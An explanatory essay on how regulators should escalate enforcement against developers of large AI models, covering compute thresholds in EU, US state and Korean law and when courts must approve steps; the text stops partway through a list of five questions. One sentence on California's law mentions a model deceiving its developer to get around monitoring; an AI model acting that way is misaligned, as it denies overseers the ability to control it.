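# Tiered enforcement for AI developers: when escalation should need a judge's approval

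## What AI developers must declare, and who can act when they do not

Under tiered enforcement, a regulator answers a breach of a rule with a mild step and moves to harsher ones if the breach continues or turns out to be serious. Tax offices and food inspectors work roughly like this. Since 2025, legislators in the European Union and three US states have placed duties on the companies that train the largest AI models, usually called developers (EU law calls them providers of general-purpose AI models). If a developer ignores those duties, the regulator can escalate in a similar way, from demanding records, to entering premises or examining the model, to levying a fine, and finally to ordering the developer to suspend the model. For each step, legislators have to decide whether the regulator may act alone or must involve a judge, and if so, whether before or after the step.

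That decision depends partly on what the developer had to do in the first place, and most of the duties hang on one number.

### Training compute

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters, often billions of them, as it processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. Laws give the totals as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros.

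Nobody tallies the operations one by one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer developers two ways to estimate them. A developer can start from the hardware and compute

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of a chip in operations per second, and U the share of that peak the chips reached on average. One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23. By the same arithmetic a run of 10^25 needs about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 such chips working for a little over three weeks, and 10^26 needs ten times as much.

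The other method estimates C from the model's design. For many large language models, C is close to 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, counting repeats. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, C is about 7.5 × 10^22.

Under the Commission's reading, a developer should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The developer may leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score outputs during training. It may also leave out the compute used to train a larger "parent" model that it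 then distils into a smaller one. This looks like a real gap, since distillation is a good way to get a capable model with little compute.

The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, in the developer's best judgement. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 could therefore have a true total of 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold.

### Why the number triggers duties

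A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which a duty applies. The Commission's case for using one is mostly practical. Compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data into one figure that a developer can estimate fairly easily. Companies also allocate chips before a large run starts, so they can know whether they will cross the threshold before the model exists and anyone can test what it is able to do.

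The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, and the EU's AI Act treats it as one. Crossing the threshold of 10^25 operations creates a presumption that the developer may try to rebut, and the Commission can also include models below it. The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes it outdated. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), summarising a report by the news service MLex on an internal note, listed a review of the threshold among that year's priorities. The statutory threshold was still 10^25 in late July 2026.

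As its safeguard, California instead requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold lets developers tell in advance, but outsiders have to guess at N, L and U because the records are held by the developer and perhaps the cloud company that rents it the chips.

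### The duties in the European Union

Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The presumption makes it a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models, whose effects could spread widely across the Union. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026, did not change this threshold.

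Article 52 of the same European Commission consolidated text requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. The Commission expects a developer to estimate the total computation before its large pre-training run, to notify if the estimate crosses the threshold, and otherwise to keep tracking its computation for the rest of the model's life. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits and explains how the developer reached it. This is the closest thing in current law to a compute declaration, a developer's statement to a regulator of how much computation it used or will use.

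With its notification, a developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept safety measures as grounds for changing the classification, because it treats them as a way of managing the risk. The developer's duties apply while the Commission decides whether to accept the arguments. If the Commission learns of a model that the developer did not declare, it can designate the model itself and may fine the developer for the omission. It can also use a separate list of criteria to designate a model that never crossed the 10^25 threshold, and the developer of such a model may ask for a reassessment after six months.

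Developers of all general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, supply information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's rough test for "general-purpose" is a threshold of 10^23 operations, much lower than the one for systemic risk, together with an ability to generate language, images or video. Developers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate their models, mitigate the risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for these models (*Article 55*). Companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission if its developer neglects these duties.

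Only the Commission can enforce these duties. They have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to demand information, examine models, require corrective measures and impose fines began on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties started have until August 2027 to comply. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office says it will usually begin with technical compliance dialogues and turn to its formal powers if those fail.

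### The duties in California, New York and Illinois

The state laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and most of what they require is publication.

California came first with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold, and a large frontier developer as one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,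 or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

Large developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. It describes how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it secures the model's weights (the parameters, which a thief could use to run the model), and how it handles risks from using its models internally. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of internal-use risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

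Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovery, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is injured, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

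SB 53 requires a developer to act on a compute figure but not to file that figure with anyone, so a state official who suspects that a company has crossed 10^26 has no declaration to start from. California's count could also differ from the European one. It includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but the statute doesn't mention synthetic data, which the Commission counts. The civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones have reporting duties but face no penalty under that section for ignoring them.

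New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original text with one much closer to California's. The framework and transparency report requirements are almost word for word the same. The incident deadline is shorter, at 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. That second trigger should make it harder for a company to delay the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion. The regulator, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, must also agree to the schedule for internal-use summaries.

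New York also requires large developers to register. They must file disclosure statements, renew them every two years and pay assessments that fund the office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Department may add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could require a compute declaration without a new statute.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison written shortly before the governor signed it, found the same 72-hour deadline as in New York and a similar duty to keep ownership and business filings up to date. Illinois differs in requiring large developers to hire independent auditors. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, according to the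 law firm Latham & Watkins, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law.

Congress could limit all three. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from mid-2026, would copy much of their content into federal law and bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models specifically.

### The federal rule that never took effect

The US government also came close to requiring companies to declare their compute. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency in the Department of Commerce, proposed that companies report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. They would also have had to report any computing cluster with fast internal links and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, and then answer the Bureau's questions about matters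 such as security and safety test results.

The proposal's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president collect information about industries that matter for national defence. President Biden had ordered the reporting in an executive order of October 2023. Separate reports on computing clusters would have given officials the number of chips and their speed, which they could have used to check a company's training figure. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Bureau had issued a final rule, and the proposal went no further. An executive order of June 2026 instead sets up a voluntary scheme in which some developers share models with the government before release.

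### Three ways a court can come in

When a developer does not file a required declaration, or files a false one, the regulator's options depend on when the law involves a judge. There are three basic arrangements.

When a court can review a regulator's decision only afterwards, the decision binds at once and the developer may challenge it later. Similarly, if an inspector fines a restaurant owner for a dirty kitchen and she thinks the inspector got it wrong, she has to appeal. She must still pay by the date on the notice unless a court suspends the fine. The EU's classification procedure works this way. When the Commission rejects a developer's arguments, no judge has to confirm the decision, and the developer must comply while it decides whether to sue.

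When enforcement goes through a court, it is the regulator that has to go to the judge. The regulator may decide or propose, but nobody can force anything on the developer until a court orders it. A contested subpoena is the usual example. A US agency sends a company a written demand for its accounts, and the company refuses because it thinks the demand is too broad. Ordinarily, the agency's staff cannot then take the files. They ask a court to order the company to comply, the company argues its side, and it risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys the court. California's penalties work the same way, since the Attorney General has to bring a civil action to recover them.

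Under prior approval, a regulator cannot take a step until a court or another independent body has authorised it. Police who want to search a house, for example, ordinarily put their evidence to a judge, who grants or refuses a warrant. The householder usually does not know about the application, because a warning would give him time to remove or hide evidence. The judge therefore hears only the police's side, and the householder can object only after the search.

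Enforcement through a court and prior approval both require a judge to rule before anyone uses force, so they are easy to confuse. They differ in what the regulator can do before that ruling. An agency can send a subpoena on its own authority, and most recipients comply, so only the disputes reach a court. With a warrant, every case goes to a judge, including those that nobody would have contested. Legislators can also combine the two, and often do. For example, a householder can still challenge a search afterwards by arguing that the judge should not have granted the warrant.

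### How closely the court looks

The effect of court review depends on how much of a decision the court may reopen. Suppose a regulator fines a developer after finding that its model crossed a compute threshold once the compute used to generate discarded synthetic data, which the developer had left out, was added to the total. Many courts would review the factual part of that finding with some deference. American judges commonly ask whether "substantial evidence" supports it, and EU judges, on complex technical assessments, ask whether the authority made a "manifest error". Under either test, a judge can uphold a figure that she would not have reached herself.

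In de novo review, the court decides facts and law afresh and gives no weight to the regulator's findings. In the example, the judge would hear both sides' engineers and work out the total herself. She would also decide whether discarded data counts. The Commission's guidelines do not settle that question even in Europe, because they do not bind developers and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

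A court with full jurisdiction can re-examine facts and law, and can change a penalty as well as annul it. Without full jurisdiction, a judge who thinks a €10 million fine should have been €4 million may only be able to annul the decision and leave the regulator to start again. The EU treaties use the term "unlimited jurisdiction" for much the same power, which allows the court to raise a fine as well as lower it.

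The question of how much a court should defer to a regulator arises only when the regulator has already made a decision. In a civil action like California's, the Attorney General alleges a violation, and the court makes the first binding finding on whether the developer broke the law.

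## Grading breaches and setting the rules for moving up

A judge can tell whether a regulator went too far only if legislators have set out which measures each breach allows. Developers need these rules too, so that a company that files a week late knows to expect a reminder and not an inspection.

### Telling one breach from another

Suppose a developer tells the EU's AI Office that a training run took 8 × 10^24 operations, which is under the threshold of 10^25. The true figure is 1.3 × 10^25, so the reported one is well outside the 30% tolerance. The whole error comes from the chips' utilisation rate, which the developer put at 40% when the real average was 65%. An investigator cannot tell from the wrong number alone whether the developer made a mistake or lied, so she has to find out how the developer arrived at it.

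| Breach | In this example | Evidence that marks it out |
|---|---|---|
| Late filing | The developer sends the right figure after the deadline | The figure checks out, and the developer sent it unprompted or after one reminder |
| Honest miscount | The developer took 40% from earlier runs | A dated note of the method, reasonable at the time, and a prompt correction once better data came in |
| Careless error | The chip logs showed 65% for weeks and nobody updated the estimate | Records already in the developer's hands that would have exposed the mistake to anyone who checked |
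| Refusal to answer | The AI Office asks for the logs and gets nothing | A clear written request, a deadline, proof that the logs exist, and no legal objection still pending |
| Knowing falsehood | An internal budget shows 1.3 × 10^25 on the day of the filing | A document or witness showing that whoever approved the filing knew the true figure |
| Repeated breach | The developer makes the same mistake on its next run | An earlier notice about the same failing, recent enough to count |

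The law already draws some of these distinctions. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows fines when a developer broke the rules "intentionally or negligently", so an honest miscount should not lead to a fine, though a careless one might. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

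Refusal is hard to grade. A developer that says the regulator has no power to ask a question is making a legal argument, and should be able to do so without being treated as defiant. A developer that doesn't reply may be hiding any of the other breaches, including the worst. If refusal is punished less than a proven lie, a developer that has lied will refuse to hand over the logs that prove it. The consequences of refusal therefore need to rise until they are at least as severe as those of the lie it could be hiding.

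The company holds most of the evidence in the table, so a regulator's first classification has to be provisional, and the regulator should be able to move a breach up or down the list when the records arrive. Rules on repetition also need care. Three late filings by three subsidiaries of one group could have a single cause, such as a badly run compliance team, but a rule that counts legal entities separately would treat them as three first offences.

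### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, sets out the best-known model for arranging a regulator's responses. It is a pyramid with persuasion at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the tip, licence revocation. Each layer is narrower than the one below because the regulator should need it less often. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves up if the firm does not cooperate, and comes back down once the firm repairs the breach.

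Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator that punishes at once will antagonise firms that meant to comply, and those firms will put their effort into legal resistance. If it only persuades, firms that don't mean to comply will exploit it. They also argue that the severe sanctions at the top make the mild ones at the bottom work. A regulator that can only revoke licences poses little threat to a firm that files a form late, because everyone knows it won't revoke a licence over that.

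The reasoning is that of a repeated game played tit for tat, in which each side answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Say a breach gains the developer an amount g, and the regulator notices it with probability p and responds in the next round with a step that costs the developer L. The developer values the next round at a fraction δ of the present one. Complying then pays when

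p × δ × L > g

For a breach worth $10 million, with an even chance of detection and δ at 0.9, the response has to cost the developer more than about $22 million. This suits recurring duties, such as quarterly summaries, much better than a single training run. A run that puts a developer months ahead of its rivals could be worth far more than any response near the base of the pyramid would cost.

### What the tests found

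The evidence for the model is more mixed than its popularity suggests, and some of the best comes from Australian nursing homes. Braithwaite and Toni Makkai interviewed the managers of 410 homes that government inspectors had scored against 31 standards of care. In a 1991 paper on corporate deterrence, they reported that managers' beliefs about how likely and how severe punishment would be explained little of the difference in compliance. *Trust and Compliance* (1994) followed homes through to the next inspection and found that compliance improved where managers felt that inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. Another of their 1994 papers found that homes did better after inspectors criticised them firmly but respectfully, and worse after inspectors stigmatised them.

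That supports starting with persuasion. But homes weren't randomly assigned to inspectors with different styles, so some managers may have felt trusted because their homes were already improving. Heavy sanctions were also rare, so the studies provide little evidence about whether moving up the enforcement pyramid works.

In *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009), Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker surveyed large Australian businesses about their dealings with the country's competition and consumer regulator, to check whether its treatment of each firm had tracked the firm's cooperation. They found that it seldom had. Where it had, it was associated with better compliance, though this rests on what firms said about themselves. Parker had earlier studied the same agency's cartel cases and described a "compliance trap": executives who saw nothing morally wrong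 in the conduct took tough penalties as unfair and lobbied against the regulator. The same could easily happen with compute declarations, since few people think a missing operation count is morally wrong.

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), by Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer, provides the strongest evidence for escalation that I know of in the pollution literature.

"Escalation of Scrutiny" (2020) models how American industrial plants responded to the Environmental Protection Agency, which puts repeat violators of air pollution rules on a high-priority list and fines them more heavily. It estimates that pollution damage would rise by 164% if the agency levied the same fines without this escalation. The figure comes from a simulation, not an experiment, but it separates the effect of escalation from the effect of fines.

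Critics mostly object to starting at the lowest level. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), argued that step-by-step escalation is wrong for catastrophic risks because the regulator may need to go straight to the higher levels. Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky had similarly argued in *Smart Regulation* (1998) that step-by-step escalation requires repeated dealings with the same firm, which isn't possible when the harm is irreversible. Braithwaite answers that starting at the lowest level is only a presumption, which a regulator can override. That is a fair reply, but it leaves open what should justify an override.

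### Escalating for fault and escalating for danger

Critics and defenders are partly talking about different kinds of escalation. Escalation that punishes non-compliance should rise with the developer's fault, while escalation that prevents harm should rise with the danger, whoever is to blame. A regulator judges fault from filings, logs and emails, and danger from test results, incidents and the security around the model. Escalation for fault should ease when the developer makes amends, but a restriction imposed because of danger should last until the danger has passed, even if the developer has been helpful throughout.

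British workplace safety law has treated breaches and risks of serious injury separately since the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. An inspector who finds a breach can serve an improvement notice, which gives the employer time to fix it. An inspector who sees a risk of serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice, which stops the activity, without having to show that the employer broke any rule. If the employer appeals, an improvement notice is suspended until the tribunal decides, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal directs otherwise.

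A missed compute declaration is always a reason to consider escalating for fault, but whether it is also evidence of danger depends on why the developer missed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of models above the threshold have a serious danger that their developers have not dealt with. If those developers file late as often as everyone else, the chance that a model has such a danger stays at 5% after a late filing. If they lie about compute four times as often as everyone else, a proven lie raises the chance to about 17% (odds of 4 to 19, up from 1 to 19). That is a good reason to examine the model but, on its own, a weak reason to pull it from the market.

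Failing to declare a model can also be a safety problem, because in the EU a declaration brings the model into the regime that requires evaluations and incident reports. If an undeclared model never went through those evaluations, nobody knows how dangerous it is. Here too, the sensible response is to get the missing information quickly.

If breaches and dangers were handled on one ladder, running from warning to corrective order to fine to suspension, the regulator would have no breach to act on when a developer that had met every duty reported that outsiders were using its model to break into hospital networks. Another developer could reach suspension by filing its fourth late form for a harmless translation model, and its customers would lose the service over paperwork. A third, whose dangerous model was already suspended, could send in the missing declaration and argue, with some justification,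 that it had repaired the breach. Developers would also have a reason to interpret "incident" narrowly, because each incident report might move them up the ladder.

There is a case for keeping some connection, because fines may be small beside the revenue from a leading model and the threat of suspension might be the only thing that moves a determined company. The case is strongest when a developer persistently refuses to hand over evidence, since no one can then judge the danger. A legislature could address this by allowing suspension as a last penalty for refusal, with its own conditions and proof requirements, and by barring the regulator from imposing it through the emergency procedure.

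### Rules for moving up and down

A cure period is a fixed time in which a developer can repair a breach and avoid the penalty. California's consumer privacy law originally gave businesses 30 days. In July 2021 the state's Attorney General reported that 75% of the businesses he had notified complied within that time. The requirement to offer a cure period ended in 2023, after voters approved a stricter law. The 75% is a high rate of quick repair, but it does not measure how many businesses had waited for a notice before doing anything. If a business can always avoid the penalty the first time it is caught, it saves money by waiting for a notice before it complies.

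The Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy of 2000 waives the punitive part of a penalty for a company that finds a violation through its own audit, discloses it within 21 days and usually corrects it within 60. Repeat violations and those that caused serious actual harm do not qualify. A similar rule for compute declarations could cover late filings and honest miscounts, once in a set number of years, and exclude refusals and lies. Recounting from chip logs should take days or weeks, so a long cure period would be hard to justify. The regulator should also remain free to act on danger during that period.

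Written criteria let a developer predict the next enforcement step and let a court check it. They can also set the step at which each type of breach starts, so that skipping steps follows a rule. For example, a late filing might start with a reminder, a careless error with a corrective order, and a knowing falsehood with a fine. But if the criteria are too mechanical, a company can plan around them. A workable compromise is to let the regulator depart from the criteria if it gives written reasons, and to require a more senior official to approve any departure that leads to a higher step.

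Publicity works as a sanction whether or not the law classes it as one. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson studied press releases that the US workplace safety agency issued only when penalties passed a cutoff, which let him compare cases just above and just below it. Each press release improved compliance at neighbouring workplaces in the same industry about as much as 210 extra inspections would have. Frontier developers are few and watch each other closely, so the effect might carry over to them. But a regulator cannot easily take back an accusation that a developer lied, and the developer's share price may fall long before any court rules. It makes sense for the regulator to publish only after the developer has had a chance to answer, and to publish a correction just as prominently if the finding is overturned.

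### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea put a graduated scheme of this sort into law with its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires operators of AI systems above a compute threshold to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* gives the criteria as training compute above 10^26 operations, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. When the law took effect, the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met them, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

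Enforcement starts with a fact-finding investigation, which the minister may open on learning of or suspecting a breach, or on receiving a complaint, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024). Officials can inspect premises, examine business records and compel the company to submit data. If they confirm a breach, the ministry can order the company to stop and correct it. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. Two other breaches can lead to that fine without an earlier order: failing to tell users that a service runs on AI, and, for foreign companies above a certain size, failing to appoint a representative in the country. A foreign company that has paid a fine for defying an order may also have to appoint a representative, even if it is below that size. This extra duty is well designed because it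 addresses the difficulty that the company's defiance exposed.

The ministry issues corrective orders itself, and a company can challenge them afterwards. But under South Korea's general statute on administrative fines, a fine loses its effect if the company objects within 60 days, and a district court then decides the matter.

Accounts of the law disagree about what happens when a developer refuses a government inspection. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), also by a law firm, lists refusal among the breaches that can lead to a fine, and adds that the ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety. Shin & Kim and Future of Privacy Forum mention neither power, and tie orders to a confirmed violation. If those two accounts are right, a developer that turns investigators away faces no direct penalty, and the ministry would have to confirm a breach without the records that might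 prove it. The ministry would also have no way to act against a dangerous model whose developer had complied with the law.

The investigation power was controversial from the start. The ministry added it on the day a parliamentary subcommittee approved the bill in November 2024, as Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed* reported, and told lawmakers that it was for problems such as deepfake crimes. One lawmaker's aide complained that the state could now investigate companies whenever it wanted. A civic group objected instead that the bill contained no sanctions for prohibited kinds of AI. The ministry later drafted exceptions that let officials skip an investigation if they already hold enough evidence, or if the complaint is for personal gain or meant to obstruct officials. Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation'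 Clause in AI Basic Act* criticised these exceptions for lacking clear criteria. They also do little for a company worried about arbitrary treatment, because they allow officials to skip an investigation but never require it.

For at least the first year, the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations. According to Shin & Kim, the pause also covers corrective orders. The government has said it may extend the period. The argument for the pause is that companies were not ready. Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, cites a survey in which 98% of 101 Korean AI startups had no system for complying. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reported that an Amazon Web Services policy chief praised the guidance-first approach, though the company has an interest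 in light enforcement. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* is more critical, and quotes documents in which the ministry sought an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

The startups' lack of preparation is a decent argument for a cure period, but it hardly applies to a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. The exception for serious harm also unhelpfully ties danger to fault, because the ministry waits for a grave harm before it looks for a breach. It can then order the company to correct the breach and fine it $20,000 if it refuses.

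No investigation, corrective order or fine under the Act appears to have become public by November 2026. Officials have mostly given advice. Companies can ask the ministry to decide whether their service counts as "high-impact" AI, the law's category for uses such as healthcare and hiring. About ten had done so by September, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). The ministry is revising its guidelines on that category and aims to finish in January 2027, or by mid-2027 at the latest.

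Lawmakers have begun to look at danger separately. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, the reporter 안 (2026) counted nine amendment bills between late June and early August 2026. One would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. In November the presidential council on AI strategy adopted principles for future legislation, summarised in OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련*. The council wants ministries to amend the Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, and to respond immediately to any confirmed danger to life, safety or basic rights that current rules clearly do not cover.

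## How to decide whether a step needs a judge first

South Korea's ministry can issue a corrective order alone, but a district court decides the matter if a company objects to a fine. Anyone designing a similar scheme needs a reason for requiring a judge at some steps and not others. Judges have worked on that problem for decades, mostly in cases about benefit payments, price fixing and army discipline, and their answers apply fairly well to AI developers.

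### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking liberty or property without due process of law, and this protects companies as well as people. Judges usually apply three factors from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process is due and whether it must come before the government acts.

Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. Four years later a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that his disability appeared to have ended. The letter gave reasons and invited further evidence. Eldridge disputed one point in writing, the agency stood by its conclusion, and the Social Security Administration stopped the payments. Only then could he ask for reconsideration, a hearing and then court review. He sued, arguing that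 he was entitled to a hearing before the payments stopped.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure (and how far extra safeguards would reduce it), and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. It ruled against Eldridge. Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, so the Court thought he probably had less to lose than the welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the only case in which it had required something close to a trial in advance. Medical reports settle most disability decisions, so an oral hearing would catch few extra mistakes. Eldridge could see the file and answer in writing, and he would have received back payments if he had won later. Hearings for everyone who asked would have been expensive. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that the family had lost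 its home and furniture after the payments stopped, and back payments would not have put that right.

The Court explained that a person has a claim to a hearing before the government acts only if a later hearing could not give full relief. The earlier hearing need not be before a judge. A state that wanted to suspend a driver's licence had to hold only a limited hearing first, on whether the driver was probably at fault. A federal agency could dismiss an employee after giving him the charge and a chance to reply, and hold the full hearing later. A regulator that sends a developer a draft order and considers its answer may therefore have done all that due process requires. Searches and some penalties follow stricter rules, but for most other steps legislators choose whether to require a judge's prior approval.

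### The right to a court in Europe

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK and every EU member state, gives anyone facing a "criminal charge" the right to a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. It also applies, with somewhat looser guarantees, to disputes over civil rights and obligations. The EU has not joined the Convention, but its Charter of Fundamental Rights gives rights that correspond to the Convention's the same meaning.

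The European Court of Human Rights decides for itself what counts as criminal, so that governments cannot avoid the criminal guarantees by relabelling punishments as administrative. It uses the Engel criteria, named after a 1976 case about soldiers whom the Dutch army had punished for breaches of discipline. The Court's *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) lists them as the classification of the offence in national law, the nature of the offence, and the severity of the heaviest penalty the law allows. An offence is criminal if national law classifies it that way, but even if national law calls it administrative, either of the other two criteria can be enough to make it criminal. To judge the nature of an offence, the Court considers, among other things, whether the rule aims to punish or deter, and whether it binds the public at large or only a particular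 group. In the 1976 case, several months in a disciplinary unit counted as criminal punishment, but two days of strict arrest did not.

A fine under the EU's AI Act would probably count as criminal. The maximum is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that is more than €9 billion (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). The Commission could reply that the Act binds only a small group of companies, much as bar rules bind only lawyers, and the European Court of Human Rights has refused to treat a lawyer's disciplinary fine as criminal. But banking rules also bind a small group, and in *Mereghetti v. Italy* the Court reasoned that they protect savings and the sound management of banks, which are general interests that criminal law usually protects.

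Even when a fine is criminal in this sense, a judge does not have to impose it. In 2003, Italy's competition authority fined A. Menarini Diagnostics, which sold diabetes tests, €6 million for fixing prices and sharing out the market. The company paid in January 2004, while its challenge was still before the courts, and it lost at all three levels of the Italian system. The lowest court called its own review "weak". The court could check whether the authority's reasoning was sensible and technically coherent, but it could not replace the authority's technical assessment with its own.

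In *Affaire A. Menarini Diagnostics S.R.L. c. Italie* (2011), six of the seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights found no violation. They held that an authority may punish first, as long as a court with full jurisdiction can then re-examine every relevant question of fact and law. They found that the Italian courts had met that standard, because those courts had examined the evidence and checked the authority's technical assessments, and could change the fine.

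Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque dissented, arguing that a court does not have full jurisdiction if it may not substitute its own technical judgement for the authority's. He counted more than 60 references to the authority's decision in the lowest court's judgment and more than 40 in the appeal judgment, and concluded that the judges had merely repeated it. Judge András Sajó endorsed his approach but voted with the majority, only because he thought the appeal court had, in practice, reviewed the case more fully than it claimed.

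That disagreement would matter in a dispute over whether a developer's chips ran at 40% or 65% of their peak speed. Under the weak standard, a judge checks only whether the regulator's estimate is coherent, while the dissenting judge's standard comes close to de novo review. The Court followed *Menarini* unanimously in a 2020 case about fines from Italy's communications regulator, according to AEA-EAL's *ECHR Judgment Edizioni Del Roma Societa Cooperativa A.R.L. and Edizioni del Roma* (2020). But Bronckers and Vallery noted in an article on *Menarini* that lawyers have long questioned whether this kind of enforcement, which gives the authority wide discretion, is compatible with a fair trial.

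Orders that prevent harm mostly fall outside the criminal part of Article 6. For example, when British customs officers seized an Air Canada aircraft, the Court found no criminal charge against the airline. A developer could probably still challenge a suspension in court, but under the looser civil guarantees. The criminal part might apply if a regulator suspended a developer to punish it for refusing to hand over evidence, since the Court has accepted that even demolishing a house built without planning permission can be a penalty.

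### Five questions to ask of any power

*Mathews* sets a minimum, and *Menarini* covers what must follow a fine. Neither case specifies exactly when a legislator should require a judge's approval first, but their reasoning suggests five questions.

1. Can a later ruling undo the harm of a mistake? This comes straight from *Mathews*. A court can refund a fine with interest. It cannot easily bring back customers who moved to a rival while a model was off the market.
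2. Does the step take officials onto the premises or expose secrets? No court can make an inspector forget a design she has seen, so this is partly the same question again. It needs its own place because a surprise inspection gives the developer no chance to object, which leaves a judge as the only outsider who can check the request beforehand.
3. Does the step punish? If so, the Engel criteria and *Menarini* require at least a later court with full jurisdiction. In the United States, the right to a jury can oblige the government to seek certain penalties in court from the start.
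4. What does waiting cost? The cost may be harm to the public or the loss of evidence, and it can be as irreversible as a mistaken order. Once outsiders have copied a model's weights, for example, no later order will get the copies back.
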